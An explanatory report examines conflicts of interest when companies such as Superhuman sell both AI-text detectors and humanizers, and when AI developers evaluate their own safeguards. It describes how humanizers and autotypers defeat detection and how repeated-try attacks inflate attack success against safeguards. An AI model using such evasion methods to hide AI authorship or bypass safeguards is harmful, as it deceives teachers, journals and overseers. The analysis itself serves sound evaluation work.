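# Conflicts of interest when firms profit from both evasion and detection

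## What detectors, evasion tools and conflicts of interest are

A conflict of interest arises when someone trusted to judge or report honestly gains from a particular answer, whether or not this affects their judgment. In artificial intelligence (AI), this happens when a company supplies both a product and most of the public information about how well it withstands attack. Some companies sell software that detects AI-written text as well as software that helps such text pass as human. Developers of AI models test their own protections against misuse and publish the results. Outsiders have trouble checking claims about either the detectors or the protections. The economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) note in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that published accuracy figures for text detectors often rest on private data and a single cut-off score.

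### The products and who pays for them

An AI detector is software that estimates whether AI made a piece of text, sound or imagery. CELT, the teaching centre of the University of Kentucky, describes two common methods for text. One compares the style of a passage with known patterns in language models' writing. The other trains a classifier on large collections of human and AI writing to recognize patterns typical of each. Both methods produce a probability. Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can point to the page a student copied from, a detector has no comparable evidence to show. The first AI detector appeared in January 2023, and dozens are now on the market.

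Schools and universities buy detectors, which are becoming a significant expense for them, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Even honest students often pay 10 to 20 dollars a month to scan their work before they hand it in, because detectors sometimes flag legitimate writing. However, CELT advises against using detectors to assess students, and its university holds no licence for one.

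A humanizer rewrites AI-generated text so that it reads as human and detectors are less likely to flag it. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 commercial humanizers from a public leaderboard that runs them every month on the same source texts and passes the output to seven commercial detectors. On average, the detectors gave the weakest tool's output a 0.13 probability of being human and the strongest tool's a 0.96 probability. Depending on the tool, the rewriting changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35 to 65% of the documents that contained any. Humanizers are advertised mainly to students, but scientists use them too. A related product, the autotyper, types finished text into a document at human speed and adds fake typos, so that a suspicious teacher who checks the version history will think a person wrote it.

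A safeguard is a measure an AI developer adds to stop its model from being misused or misbehaving. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes measures that stop people with access from getting harmful output, such as training the model to refuse, from measures that keep hostile users off the system. Customers seldom buy safeguards separately, so the developer pays for measures that everyone else relies on.

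### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags as AI-made. Its false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of AI-made items that it fails to flag. Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which an item is flagged. Raising the cut-off means that fewer innocent writers are accused, but more AI text goes undetected.

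Jabarian and Imas measured the trade-off between flagging human text and missing AI text, using 1,992 human passages and an equal number from each of four AI models. Raising the cut-off of the commercial detector Originality.ai from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced its false positive rate from 0.27% to 0.11%, but increased the share of GPT-4.1 passages it missed from 11% to almost 22%. A school worried about false accusations might accept that trade-off, but a site with a serious fake review problem probably would not. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that a buyer first set the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, then compare how much AI text each detector misses within that limit. A buyer can't make this comparison from a seller's single accuracy figure.

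### A thousand essays

Suppose a college tests a detector on 1,000 essays, 800 by humans and 200 by AI. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the human essays (8 errors) and misses 2% of the AI essays (4 errors). It makes 12 errors in all, so it is 98.8% accurate.

Now suppose students had run 100 of the 200 AI essays through a humanizer, and the detector misses 40% of those. It still misses 2 of the 100 unaltered essays, so it misses 42 in total.

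| | All AI essays plain | Half of the AI essays humanized |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays wrongly flagged | 8 of 800 | 8 of 800 |
| AI essays missed | 4 of 200 | 42 of 200 |
| Total errors | 12 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| False negative rate | 2% | 21% |

The miss rate has gone up tenfold, but accuracy has dropped by less than four points because four-fifths of the essays are human-written and the humanizer doesn't alter them. A program that called every essay human would score 80% on this set and detect none of the AI-written ones. Whoever chooses the test set therefore largely determines the headline accuracy figure. A seller can advertise 98.8% without falsifying anything by leaving out the humanized essays.

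Some measured miss rates are much higher than the 40% in the example. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published abstracts and had a language model write new ones from the same articles. The detector Pangram missed under 3% of the new abstracts, and GPTZero missed about 15%. The researchers then ran these and other AI rewrites through the humanizer Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed more than 96% of the results. If the rate in the example were 96% instead of 40%, the detector would miss 98 of the 200 AI essays but still have an accuracy of 89.4%.

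A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had got quite different results with another humanizer, StealthGPT. Pangram's miss rate stayed low, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. The studies also differ in date, kind of writing and the AI models that produced it, so the choice of humanizer may not explain the whole gap. A buyer who saw only one result would think Pangram either largely resistant to humanizers (2025) or nearly useless against them (2026).

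A detector's measured error rate depends as much on how the test texts are labelled as on which texts are chosen. Karr and colleagues also had the model polish existing abstracts without seeing the underlying article, as a stand-in for a writer who uses AI to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 80% of the polished abstracts from 2023 to 2025. That is a 20% miss rate if polished text counts as AI-made, but an 80% false positive rate if it counts as the author's own work. Measurement can't settle which label is right, because that depends on what the institution allows.

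### Robustness and attack success

Robustness is how well a detector or safeguard keeps working when someone tries to defeat it. One measure of a detector's robustness is its miss rate on humanized text. The usual measure for a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to defeat it that succeed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published attack success rates usually count goals, not individual tries. A goal might be to obtain instructions for a phishing website, and a tester may attempt it once or several hundred times, which affects the reported rate. If a single try has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The number 392 comes from a real study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival attack. The study's own attack drew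 392 responses for each goal and kept the most promising, while the rival got a single response. A developer could also make a safeguard look stronger by reporting the single-try rate, even though a patient attacker will try hundreds of times.

A judge, often another AI model with its own error rates, must also decide whether each response counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each actually fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge's errors lower the measured failure rate to 46% for one system and raise it to 60% for the other.

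There is no agreed standard for settling such choices in advance. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, makes this point and asks developers to report how easily someone can bypass their safeguards, what the model can then do, and the false positive rates on harmless requests. The false positive rates are necessary because a filter that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

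In an adaptive test, the most demanding kind, the tester knows the defence and adjusts to it, as a real opponent would. Such a test can reverse the result of an easier one. In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues report that paraphrasing guided by a detector evades even robust detectors, whereas plain paraphrasing can make text easier for one well-known detector, Fast-DetectGPT, to flag. A seller who tested only against plain paraphrasing could honestly publish a reassuring result that is a poor guide to how the detector performs against a determined opponent. Some student apps, as The Star describes, scan a draft, mark the passages that look like AI and let the user rewrite them, so anyone with a subscription can carry out a basic adaptive attack.

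### Three forms of conflict

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter from a 2009 report on American medicine, distinguishes a primary interest, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research, from a secondary interest, such as money or professional advancement. A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about the primary one. Wanting to make money is legitimate in itself, and the conflict exists whether or not the money influences anyone, so identifying a conflict does not imply that anyone acted badly.

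People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that others should judge them by their actual decisions. The National Academies answer that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that those who depend on a decision often can't tell whether it was sound, or can tell only after the harm is done. A college choosing a detector is in much the same position, as is a government reading a developer's account of its own safeguards.

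For AI products the primary interest is an honest report of robustness. Three arrangements put it at risk, and they do so differently.

**A seller of both** earns money from detection and from a product that helps content avoid detection. Scribbr, a student writing service, offers on its *AI Humanizer* page to remove "the telltale signs of AI-generated text", and its site menu also lists an AI detector. Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, offers professors a tool that checks a document's history and offers students one that humanizes text. Such a firm can find customers among students whose essays have been flagged or who fear false accusations.

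**A developer that tests its own safeguards** has a conflict of interest even without a second product. It wants to release its model, a low attack success rate helps it do so, and its own staff choose the attacks and the judge. There is still good reason for the developer to run these tests, because it knows the system best and can test parts of it that outsiders never see. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered, but it does not ask developers to stop testing.

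**Some evaluators depend on the company they evaluate.** An outside tester may need the company's money, its permission to publish or access to its product. This is also true of evaluators whose staff work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Dependence comes in degrees, and a small amount does not always lead to a favorable result. Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its software interface, then report that Pangram missed nearly all humanized text.

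### Selling evasion and testing one's own defences

Attacking a detector or safeguard is not in itself a sign of a conflict of interest. Developers hire "red teams" to break their safeguards, and some run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they report. Detector companies do similar work. 李惠钰 (Li Huiyu, 2026) reports in the *China Science Daily* article *“人性化”工具可消除AI生成文本的痕迹，引发科学家警惕* that Pangram ran early tests on the output of a new humanizer for research papers. Its chief executive, Max Spero, said Pangram had caught most but not all of the AI-generated language and was building an upgrade to detect the use of humanizers.

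When a company attacks its own detector to improve it, it reports any successful method to the people who can fix the weakness, and the method loses its value once they do. If the company instead sells evasion to the public, customers use the method against a third party, such as a teacher or a journal, and the company earns money for as long as the method works. A company that sells both detection and evasion may use much the same technology for both purposes, so outsiders can't easily tell which one a given piece of research served.

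Some people dispute that humanizers sell evasion. Misha Teplitskiy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, told Li that they reduce the disadvantage for scientists whose first language is not English. The tool's developer says he distinguishes the tool from the conduct of people who use it without disclosure. Michael Lauer, who long oversaw outside grants at the US National Institutes of Health, calls using a humanizer to get past detection software very serious misconduct. The conflict of interest exists on either view, because even if every customer had an innocent purpose, a firm that also sold detection would gain from the fear of being flagged. A company that tests its own defences still has a conflict in reporting, because it decides which results to publish.

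Several kinds of evidence can help establish whether these conflicts change what buyers and the public are told, though some support stronger conclusions than others. Case reports can show that a conflict exists and how a firm presents it to customers, but they seldom show that it changed a reported figure. Economic theory can predict when a paid adviser will give slanted advice, given assumptions about reputation and repeat business. Experiments on checkers paid by those they check can isolate the effect of that arrangement, though results from other industries may not apply to AI. Outside tests can reveal a gap between advertised and measured performance, but the gap may come from the conflict, a different test set, or better attacks developed since the claim was made. The record of outside evaluators indicates how much access and freedom to publish companies grant in practice.

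## Companies that sell both detection and evasion

Superhuman is the best-documented example of a company that sells both detection and evasion tools. It was called Grammarly until late 2025 and still sells the writing assistant of that name. In June 2026 it agreed to buy GPTZero, a detector with 19 million registered users. Superhuman already had a humanizer, its own detector, and a tool that records how someone wrote a document.

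### What Superhuman sells, and to whom

Superhuman's customers include both students and the institutions that assess them. The company reports 40 million daily users and 3,000 educational institutions. Education provides about a third of Grammarly's annual revenue of more than $700 million, according to The Next Web's *A Princeton grad’s $30M AI detector is selling to Superhuman*.

Grammarly's main product for teachers is Authorship, which it launched in 2024. It tracks a document as someone writes it and labels text as typed, pasted or generated with AI. Grammarly contrasted it with tools that judge text by algorithm, and Jenny Maxwell, the company's head of education, complained at the time of an "overreliance on imperfect AI detection tools". By June 2026, Grammarly's own AI detector had become one of its fastest-growing products.

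Even free accounts include the humanizer, according to Grammarly's *Humanizer user guide*. In Grammarly for Education, the version for schools and universities, the humanizer is on by default once an institution enables the company's document editor, though an administrator can restrict it. A university could therefore pay Grammarly to help check how students write and also give those students a humanizer without anyone having decided to.

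Staff at the University at Buffalo recorded a demonstration of the paid version of Grammarly for their colleagues. When they asked its chat assistant for help with a 500-word essay on clowns in Shakespeare's tragedies, it wrote the whole essay. The humanizer then proposed revisions paragraph by paragraph, which a student could accept without reading. The AI detector was available alongside the humanizer. The university describes the humanizer as a way to "disguise" where the writing came from.

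Grammarly rejects that description. Its *Humanize AI* page says the tool improves clarity, tone and flow and "does not aim to bypass detection", but concedes that the rewriting may change or remove features that detectors commonly flag. The page also warns that using a humanizer to hide AI use in academic work could count as cheating, and recommends Authorship to anyone who needs to disclose how they wrote something. These statements are consistent, since a tool can help users avoid detection without being intended for that purpose. But a student who wants to avoid being caught is paying for that effect, and Grammarly earns the same subscription fee whatever the user's motive.

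### The purchase of GPTZero

Edward Tian built GPTZero during his final year at Princeton, in the weeks after ChatGPT became popular. By June 2026 it had 30 million dollars in annual recurring revenue and about 30 employees, and had raised only 13.5 million dollars from investors. The companies did not disclose the price of the deal, but the data firm PitchBook valued GPTZero at more than 88 million dollars. In *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites a person familiar with the deal who said it returned at least ten times the money raised, which would mean at least 135 million dollars.

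GPTZero's revenue is at most about 4% of Grammarly's, so if a stronger detector drove customers away from the writing business, Superhuman would have far more revenue at risk there than in detection. That is a reason to watch the detector, but not evidence that anyone has weakened it.

When Superhuman announced the deal, it said its authenticity tools "address both sides of the equation". In context, the two sides are readers, who want to know where a text came from, and writers, who want to use AI responsibly and still sound like themselves. Superhuman did not mean detection and evasion, though critics have described the arrangement that way. The Next Web wrote that Superhuman "sits on both sides of the trade" because Grammarly generates AI text, flags it and offers to humanize it.

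The company also gave a technical reason for the deal. Detectors learn from different data, so one may flag a sentence that another passes. In a longer post, Superhuman argued that two detectors are better than one and that GPTZero's specialised knowledge would complement its own data on how people write. It added that its existing detector ranked first on RAID, a public benchmark that includes deliberate attempts to fool detectors. GPTZero wanted to reach more people. Users had often asked for detection inside their email, and Superhuman already had millions of email users. GPTZero told customers that nothing would change for them day to day and that its mission remained the same.

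Less than two years earlier, GPTZero had warned against this kind of ownership. In a press release for its writing-record tool, GPTZero (2024) contrasted itself with detectors built by companies that "profit off AI usage", naming OpenAI and Grammarly. Tian said that businesses that gain from generating AI content "have less incentive to invest in proper AI detection". He had an interest in saying this because he was promoting a product against competitors, but his argument about incentives now applies to GPTZero's owner. Neither the 2026 announcement nor GPTZero's post explains why the argument no longer holds, or describes any barrier between the detection team and the humanizer's developers.

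The companies also had an interest in how large the problem looked. Superhuman justified the purchase partly by citing a study by the firm Graphite, which it summarised as showing that half of the internet is now AI-generated. GPTZero describes the same finding as research it conducted with Graphite, so a seller of detection helped produce the figure. Superhuman's formal announcement makes a narrower claim, that half of the articles published online are primarily AI-generated. The longer post also reports that people wrote 86% of the articles that appear in Google Search. BetaKit's *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero* found that a public tracker associated with GPTZero put the AI share of internet content at 16%. These numbers probably measure different things, and all of them may be right. But a buyer who hears only "half of the internet" will overestimate how much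 AI text they are likely to encounter.

Platforms that host writing have their own reasons to dispute detector companies' estimates of how much of it is AI-assisted. Marketing consultant Andy Betts describes one such dispute, over posts on LinkedIn, in *The AI Detection False Economy* (Search Engine Journal, 2026). Dan Roth, LinkedIn's editor in chief, said that nobody can know exactly how much of the site's content is AI-assisted and that anyone who claims to know "is selling a detection tool". LinkedIn questioned the companies' estimates but declined to provide comparable data.

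### Grammarly's advertising

A July 2026 New York Times report, reprinted in The Star, examined how companies market AI writing tools to students. It found that established education companies urge responsible use while running tongue-in-cheek advertisements about getting away with something. Its main example from Grammarly was a TikTok post that began "Detect AI text – it's 2026, after all" and invited viewers to "spot AI phrasing and choose edits that feel true to you".

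The post shows that Grammarly advertised detection and rewriting together, as consecutive steps for the writer. The newspaper interpreted this as a suggestion that students could pass off AI writing as their own, but the quoted words don't mention teachers or cheating, and someone who dislikes how AI prose sounds could read them as advice on style.

Some smaller companies are much more open about what their products are for. Dripwriter, which sells an autotyper, promises "believable typos and fixes". George Cusack, who directs academic AI initiatives at Carleton College, said he finds apps openly marketed for cheating less of a problem than those marketed as help. He objected to Grammarly because the company presents it to students as a benign helper when it will do everything for them. A teacher who sees Dripwriter on a student's computer knows what it is for, but a student with Grammarly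 may have used it for anything from checking spelling to writing a complete essay.

Maxwell, now head of education at Superhuman, told the newspaper that the race between detection and evasion was "ultimately, a dead end". She urged teachers to accept that people will do most future writing together with AI. She also estimated that about 10% of students' AI use is cheating.

### Since the purchase

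By October 2026 GPTZero had more than 20 million registered users. Lichtenberg reports that Tian and his co-founder, Alex Cui, now lead a combined "authenticity" team inside Superhuman, assigned to build their detection technology into its writing tools. Tian told him that detection was an "initial response" and a sort of "band-aid" for larger questions about writing. Maxwell's view is similar, and both may be sincere. That view would also suit a company that earns most of its money from helping people write.

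GPTZero remained on sale as a separate product after the announcement, but Superhuman plans to add the detector to Go, its assistant that works across other apps and websites. Go already includes Superhuman's humanizer, so the plan would put both tools in one assistant.

Superhuman has also kept expanding its writing tools. In November 2026 it announced a personal assistant for Go that drafts text in the user's voice and learns from past responses (Dotson, 2026, *Superhuman unveils personal AI assistant and expands Go across entire suite*). Superhuman does not present the assistant as a humanizer, and most people would use it for email and work documents. But the company is now improving software that imitates its users' writing while selling software meant to distinguish human writing from AI writing.

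Superhuman also faces a class action over a Grammarly feature that offered editing suggestions based on notable authors and academics, allegedly without their consent. According to BetaKit's summary, the complaint concerns the use of those people's names and styles, so it does not bear directly on whether Superhuman runs its detectors honestly.

### The scan-and-rewrite loop

A company that sells both detection and evasion tools can earn money at several points in a short sequence, which starts when a writer pastes a draft into a detector before handing it in. Students may do this whether they wrote all of the draft or none of it, because they expect someone else to scan it later.

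Next, the writer gets a score, sometimes with suspicious passages marked. Betts tried this with an article he had written without AI. One detector rated it 100% AI-generated, others rated it 78% and 42%, and another classified it as human-written. A couple required payment before showing a result. He does not name the products, and one person's test of a few articles can't establish an error rate. But his test shows why an honest writer might become anxious, and that writers may be charged before any rewriting.

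Betts ran an article from 2014 through one detector, which scored it 100% human and immediately offered to humanize it, with a paid upgrade. He treats this as typical of an industry that uses fear to sell its products. The case also counts against the more serious suspicion that these companies inflate AI scores to sell rewriting, because this detector scored the article correctly and still made the offer. A company that makes the same offer to everyone has less need for false alarms, although a high AI score may still make the offer more persuasive.

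In *Grammarly Revisited*, a hands-on review for Carleton College, Barker (2025) found that Grammarly's detector marked passages that might look AI-generated and then offered to write a citation for them. A student who accepted would be disclosing the AI's help. By July 2026, according to The New York Times, students could also use Grammarly to scan for phrases likely to set off a detector and replace them. Replacing those phrases gives the teacher less information about how the student wrote the essay.

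Barker found that only paying subscribers could use the detector in Grammarly's editor, while free users could use the humanizer. But an advertisement for the paid version blocked more than half of the suggestions that free users received across Grammarly's tools. Users therefore pay for a subscription that covers grammar, plagiarism checks and much else, rather than for each rewrite, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much revenue comes from people trying to avoid detection.

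Finally, the writer scans the new version and may repeat the process. Microsoft's *How to use AI detectors and humanizer tools*, a guide that promotes its Copilot assistant, recommends "a cycle of creation, humanization, and detection", repeated until the content is "both authentic and algorithmically safe". In that cycle, the writer uses the detector to decide when to stop editing, so it no longer protects the reader.

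A clean second scan is reassuring only if the teacher's detector would agree with the writer's. Betts's results suggest it often might not, and Superhuman says that detectors disagree. The purchase of GPTZero matters because many teachers use it, so a student who scans with it learns something about the result the teacher will see. Students could already do that on GPTZero's website, but once GPTZero is in Go, they will be able to do it next to a humanizer, and one company will collect money from both the student and the school.

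### Other companies with both products

Originality.ai sells a detector to editors, marketers and web publishers, and offers them a rewriting tool on its *Free AI Humanizer* page. QuillBot lists a humanizer and a detector together, for people working on essays, business reports or personal projects. Microsoft addresses its guide mainly to companies that publish marketing material. The three companies describe the rewriting quite differently.

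| Company | Detection | Rewriting | What the company says the rewriting does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | Its main product | Free tool | Gets text past many other detectors, but not Originality.ai's own |
| QuillBot | One of its writing tools | One of its writing tools | Makes text read naturally; "does not try to trick AI detectors" |
| Microsoft | A capability of Copilot | A capability of Copilot | Improves readability and helps content pass AI detection |

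Originality.ai is the most open of the three about evasion. It calls its humanizer an "AI bypasser" and tells users that the output will get past most detectors, but advises them to check first whether the rules of their project or assignment allow AI. Because the humanizer is free, the company gains mainly through advertising, since each text that gets past a competitor's detector gives customers a reason to buy Originality.ai's.

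That pitch depends on the claim that Originality.ai's detector catches what its humanizer produces. The claim may well be true, but catching its own humanizer's output would be one of the easiest robustness tests for a detector company to pass. Originality.ai controls both products, can generate as many humanized samples as it likes, and can adjust either product until the detector catches them. Passing would reveal little about how well the detector handles other developers' humanizers, which are the ones a publisher needs to worry about.

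QuillBot makes a more modest claim. In a help article titled *Why was my Humanized content still flagged as AI*, written for customers who evidently expected the humanizer to prevent that, the company says it does not try to trick detectors. It then promises advice on making a flag less likely while staying within its policy. It also tells readers that false positives are common and that detectors sometimes misclassify very clean or formal human writing. This is a candid admission from a company that offers its own detector, and it gives honest customers a reason to rewrite their work.

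Microsoft is a weaker example of a company that sells both. Its guide invites readers to explore free humanizer and detector capabilities in Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, but doesn't describe a dedicated detector sold for checking other people's work. The guide calls passing AI detection "critical", saying that search engines and social platforms may demote content that looks AI-generated. Betts disputes this for Google, saying its guidance has for years favoured helpful content regardless of how it was produced. The guide also says that detectors and humanizers promote transparency by helping people recognise AI-driven content, but it is difficult to see how rewriting a text until a detector no longer flags it would do that.

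Scribbr, the student writing service, also offers both a detector and a humanizer. These companies' public pages show that both products exist and how each company advertises them, but they don't establish that any company weakened its detector to help its humanizer or built its humanizer specifically to beat its own detector.

### How the companies defend the arrangement

The companies' best argument is that honest people need to check their work. A falsely accused student may have little chance to prove their innocence afterwards, and refusing to sell honest students a scan would leave them less informed than their teachers.

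This is a good defence of selling detection to writers, but a weaker one of selling rewriting alongside it. A student who wrote an essay unaided and then rewrites it to lower its AI-detection score has not shown that the original was honest, and may have made the essay worse. A record of the drafting would help more. Superhuman has two products that keep one, Authorship and GPTZero's Replay, which records a document keystroke by keystroke. Autotypers can fake these records, but the records still give honest students evidence that they wrote their essays, without making AI text harder to recognise.

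Companies also point out that rewriting has many legitimate uses. Grammarly lists marketers polishing advertisements, support staff answering customers and teachers editing lesson plans. In much of this work nobody forbids AI or asks about it, so tidying a stiff paragraph deceives no one. The strength of this defence depends on how many customers use the tools this way, and the companies' product pages give no breakdown. Maxwell estimates that cheating is about 10% of student AI use, and about 9% of students admitted outright cheating in a large study cited by The New York Times, but both figures concern students' use of AI in general. The share with something to hide could be much higher among people who seek out a humanizer.

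A third defence is that whoever makes AI text is well placed to recognise it. A company that runs a humanizer can produce unlimited humanized text of known origin, which its engineers would want for training a detector. Superhuman makes the related argument that its knowledge of how people write will complement GPTZero's knowledge of AI writing.

There is a little evidence that Grammarly did not design its humanizer to defeat detectors, or at least not its own. In October 2025, Barker found that Grammarly's detector could "somewhat reliably" catch AI prose, including text that the humanizer had rewritten, though it struggled with bulleted lists and brief notes. This is one reviewer's impression, without counts, but it is also evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that a company makes its detector overlook its humanizer's work.

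The company has the samples but may not use them. If customers value the humanizer partly because it keeps them from being flagged, each improvement in the company's detector makes the humanizer less attractive. Managers must then choose between the two products, and a buyer who sees only the finished detector can't tell how they chose. An independent detector company has less data but doesn't face that choice. Tian made this point in 2024, before he sold his company.

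### How common it is, and whether it has weakened any detector

The accounts that describe the practice don't include a count of companies that sell both. The New York Times says that "in some cases" the same companies sell detection tools and apps that help students cheat, and Betts refers to "several companies". The examples here come from looking for companies with both products, so they can't show what share of the dozens of detectors on the market come from companies that also sell a humanizer. Someone could make a rough count fairly easily by listing the detectors and checking what else each company sells. Tracing shared ownership would take more work, and a list of products would not show how much money each one brings in.

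It is harder to find out whether the arrangement weakens detectors. GPTZero is an unusually good test case because Jabarian and Imas measured its errors in 2025, before the 2026 merger ended its independence. Researchers could run the same kinds of text through GPTZero again, and through detectors that have not changed owners to account for newer AI models and better humanizers. They could also compare how often GPTZero misses text from Grammarly's humanizer and from competing ones. If GPTZero fell behind other detectors only on Grammarly's output, that would be grounds for suspicion, though the cause might still be technical and innocent. If it improved on everything, Superhuman could fairly say that ownership had helped.

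## What economic theory predicts

Whether a company gains by weakening its own detector depends on how its detector and humanizer affect each other's sales. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

Let r be the share of rewritten text that a detector still catches, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Schools pay more for a detector that catches more, so detection brings in 100r. Each improvement costs more than the last, so making the detector this robust costs 50r². The figures, which could be in thousands of dollars, are illustrative, and only the comparisons between them matter.

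A company that sells only the detector makes a profit of 100r − 50r², where r is the share of evasion the detector catches. Raising r by 0.01 always adds 1 to revenue, while the added cost rises from about 0.5 when r is 0.5 to about 1 when r is close to 1. The company therefore improves the detector until it catches everything, and makes a profit of 50.

If the company also sells a humanizer, that product earns 40(1 − r), because customers pay less for rewriting that the detector catches. Raising r by 0.01 still brings in 1 from schools but now loses 0.4 from humanizer customers, a net gain of 0.6. The cost of that improvement reaches 0.6 when r is 0.6, so the company stops there. Its profit is 58, compared with 50 if it had raised r to 1.

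A manager who compares the cost of the next upgrade with its return will decide that the detector is good enough, so nobody has to sabotage anything. The effect shrinks as the humanizer's share of the business falls. If the humanizer could earn at most 5 instead of 40, the company would choose an r of 0.95.

### When a strong detector sells humanizers

A better detector can also help the humanizer, a possibility the model has so far excluded. A strong, well-known detector frightens writers, and some of them will buy rewriting from the company that scanned their draft, as in the scan-and-rewrite loop. Suppose this adds 60r to the humanizer's revenue. Raising r by 0.01 then brings in 1.2 overall, which is more than it costs even when r is nearly 1, so the seller of both makes its detector as robust as the independent company does.

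| Company | Humanizer revenue | r it chooses | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | None | 1 | 50 |
| Seller of both | 40(1 − r) | 0.6 | 58 |
| Seller of both, with a detector that sends customers to the humanizer | 40(1 − r) + 60r | 1 | 110 |

The direction of the result depends on which effect is larger. With these numbers, it changes at 40r of extra revenue, where the customers gained exactly replace those lost. With 20r of extra revenue, the company would choose an r of 0.8.

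The second effect may not often be that large. When r is 1, the detector catches everything the humanizer produces, so the extra customers must want the humanizer for something other than evading that detector. They might face a different company's detector, which is the situation Originality.ai advertises for, or they might just want smoother prose. Few students whose schools use this company's detector will keep paying for rewriting that it always catches. The extra sales may also depend more on the detector's fame than on its quality, which would give the company a reason to advertise the detector but not to improve it.

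Wrongful flags can raise humanizer sales too, and r doesn't measure them. Suppose 10,000 honest students scan their essays and the detector wrongly flags 1%. If a fifth of those 100 students buy a humanizer for $15, the company takes in $300. A lower cut-off that flagged 3% would bring in $900. It would also catch more AI text, which a school might welcome until it had to deal with the false accusations. A company that sells both products thus has some reason to flag ordinary text too readily and let its own humanizer's output pass, and a single accuracy figure could hide both problems.

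### True robustness and reported robustness

The model assumes that schools pay for a detector's actual robustness, but in practice they mostly pay for the robustness the company reports. If a company reports an r of 1 and schools believe it, detection brings in 100 even if the company spends nothing on robustness. The detector-only company would earn 100 by bluffing, compared with 50 if it were honest. The seller of both would earn 140 instead of 58, because its humanizer would also work perfectly.

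So an independent company also has a reason to exaggerate. Selling a humanizer raises the gain from a successful bluff from 50 to 82, and the deterrent must be correspondingly stronger.

A "credence good" is one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI models, whose buyers rely on published scores because they can't assess the models' capabilities directly. Detectors fit the description at least as well. A humanized essay that gets past the detector looks honest to the teacher, who never learns of the miss. When a flagged student denies using AI, the teacher often can't find out whether the detector was right. A school could test the detector with essays of known origin, but it would have to repeat the test for each new humanizer. AI safeguards have a similar problem, since someone who gets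 dangerous help from a model is unlikely to report it.

A classic argument, which the economists Asseyer and Weksler trace to papers from 1978 to 1981, holds that sellers will reveal their quality voluntarily. The seller with the best product discloses its test result. Buyers then assume that every silent seller is worse, so the second-best seller discloses too, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. The argument requires results that buyers can trust and compare, and buyers who treat silence as bad news. A detector company with a poor result on humanized text can avoid staying silent by publishing its accuracy on plain AI text instead.

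### Certifiers and rating agencies

An outside tester could supply the missing information, but it has its own interests. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri studied a certifier that learns the quality of sellers' products and chooses what to tell buyers. He found that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

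A certifier can earn more by being vague. Suppose products are worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to buyers, with values spread evenly. If every seller gets the same certificate regardless of value, buyers will pay $50, the average, for a certified product. They assume an uncertified one is worthless, so each seller will pay up to $50 for the certificate. If the certifier published exact values instead, the seller of a $10 product would not pay $50 for a certificate, because buyers would pay only $10 for the product.

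*Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers that give pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. A vague certificate can still raise quality when sellers choose how much to invest in it. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), the presence of a certifier leads the seller to make a better product, though not as good as it would be if buyers knew everything. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) adds that sellers have no reason to invest unless the certifier reveals some information.

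Lizzeri's certifier is selective but truthful, whereas *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) allows the certifier to lie. The paper models credit rating agencies, which grade how likely an investment is to default and are paid by the issuer, the company selling it. The agency sets a fee and studies the investment, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the investment is good. It then shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. No issuer buys a bad rating, so an honest agency with bad news earns nothing.

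In the model, a credit rating agency inflates a rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the future profit it would lose. Some investors understand this, while others take ratings at face value. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge. Inflation is therefore more likely in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. It is also more likely for large or repeat clients.

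Competition often makes matters worse in this model of credit ratings. With two agencies, the issuer can ask both and publish only the better rating, so investors may be worse off than with one. But Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The difference depends largely on whether a seller can hide an unfavorable result and whether buyers notice. Competition does reduce overselling in an earlier model by Bolton and his co-authors, in which banks advise customers about the banks' own products. Companies that describe their own detectors are more like these banks than like rating agencies.

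An issuer that shops for ratings can mislead buyers even if every agency is honest, as Skreta and Veldkamp showed in a 2009 model that Bolton and colleagues summarise. Each agency truthfully reports what it finds, but the findings differ because the investment is hard to assess. The noisier the findings, the more the issuer gains by choosing among them.

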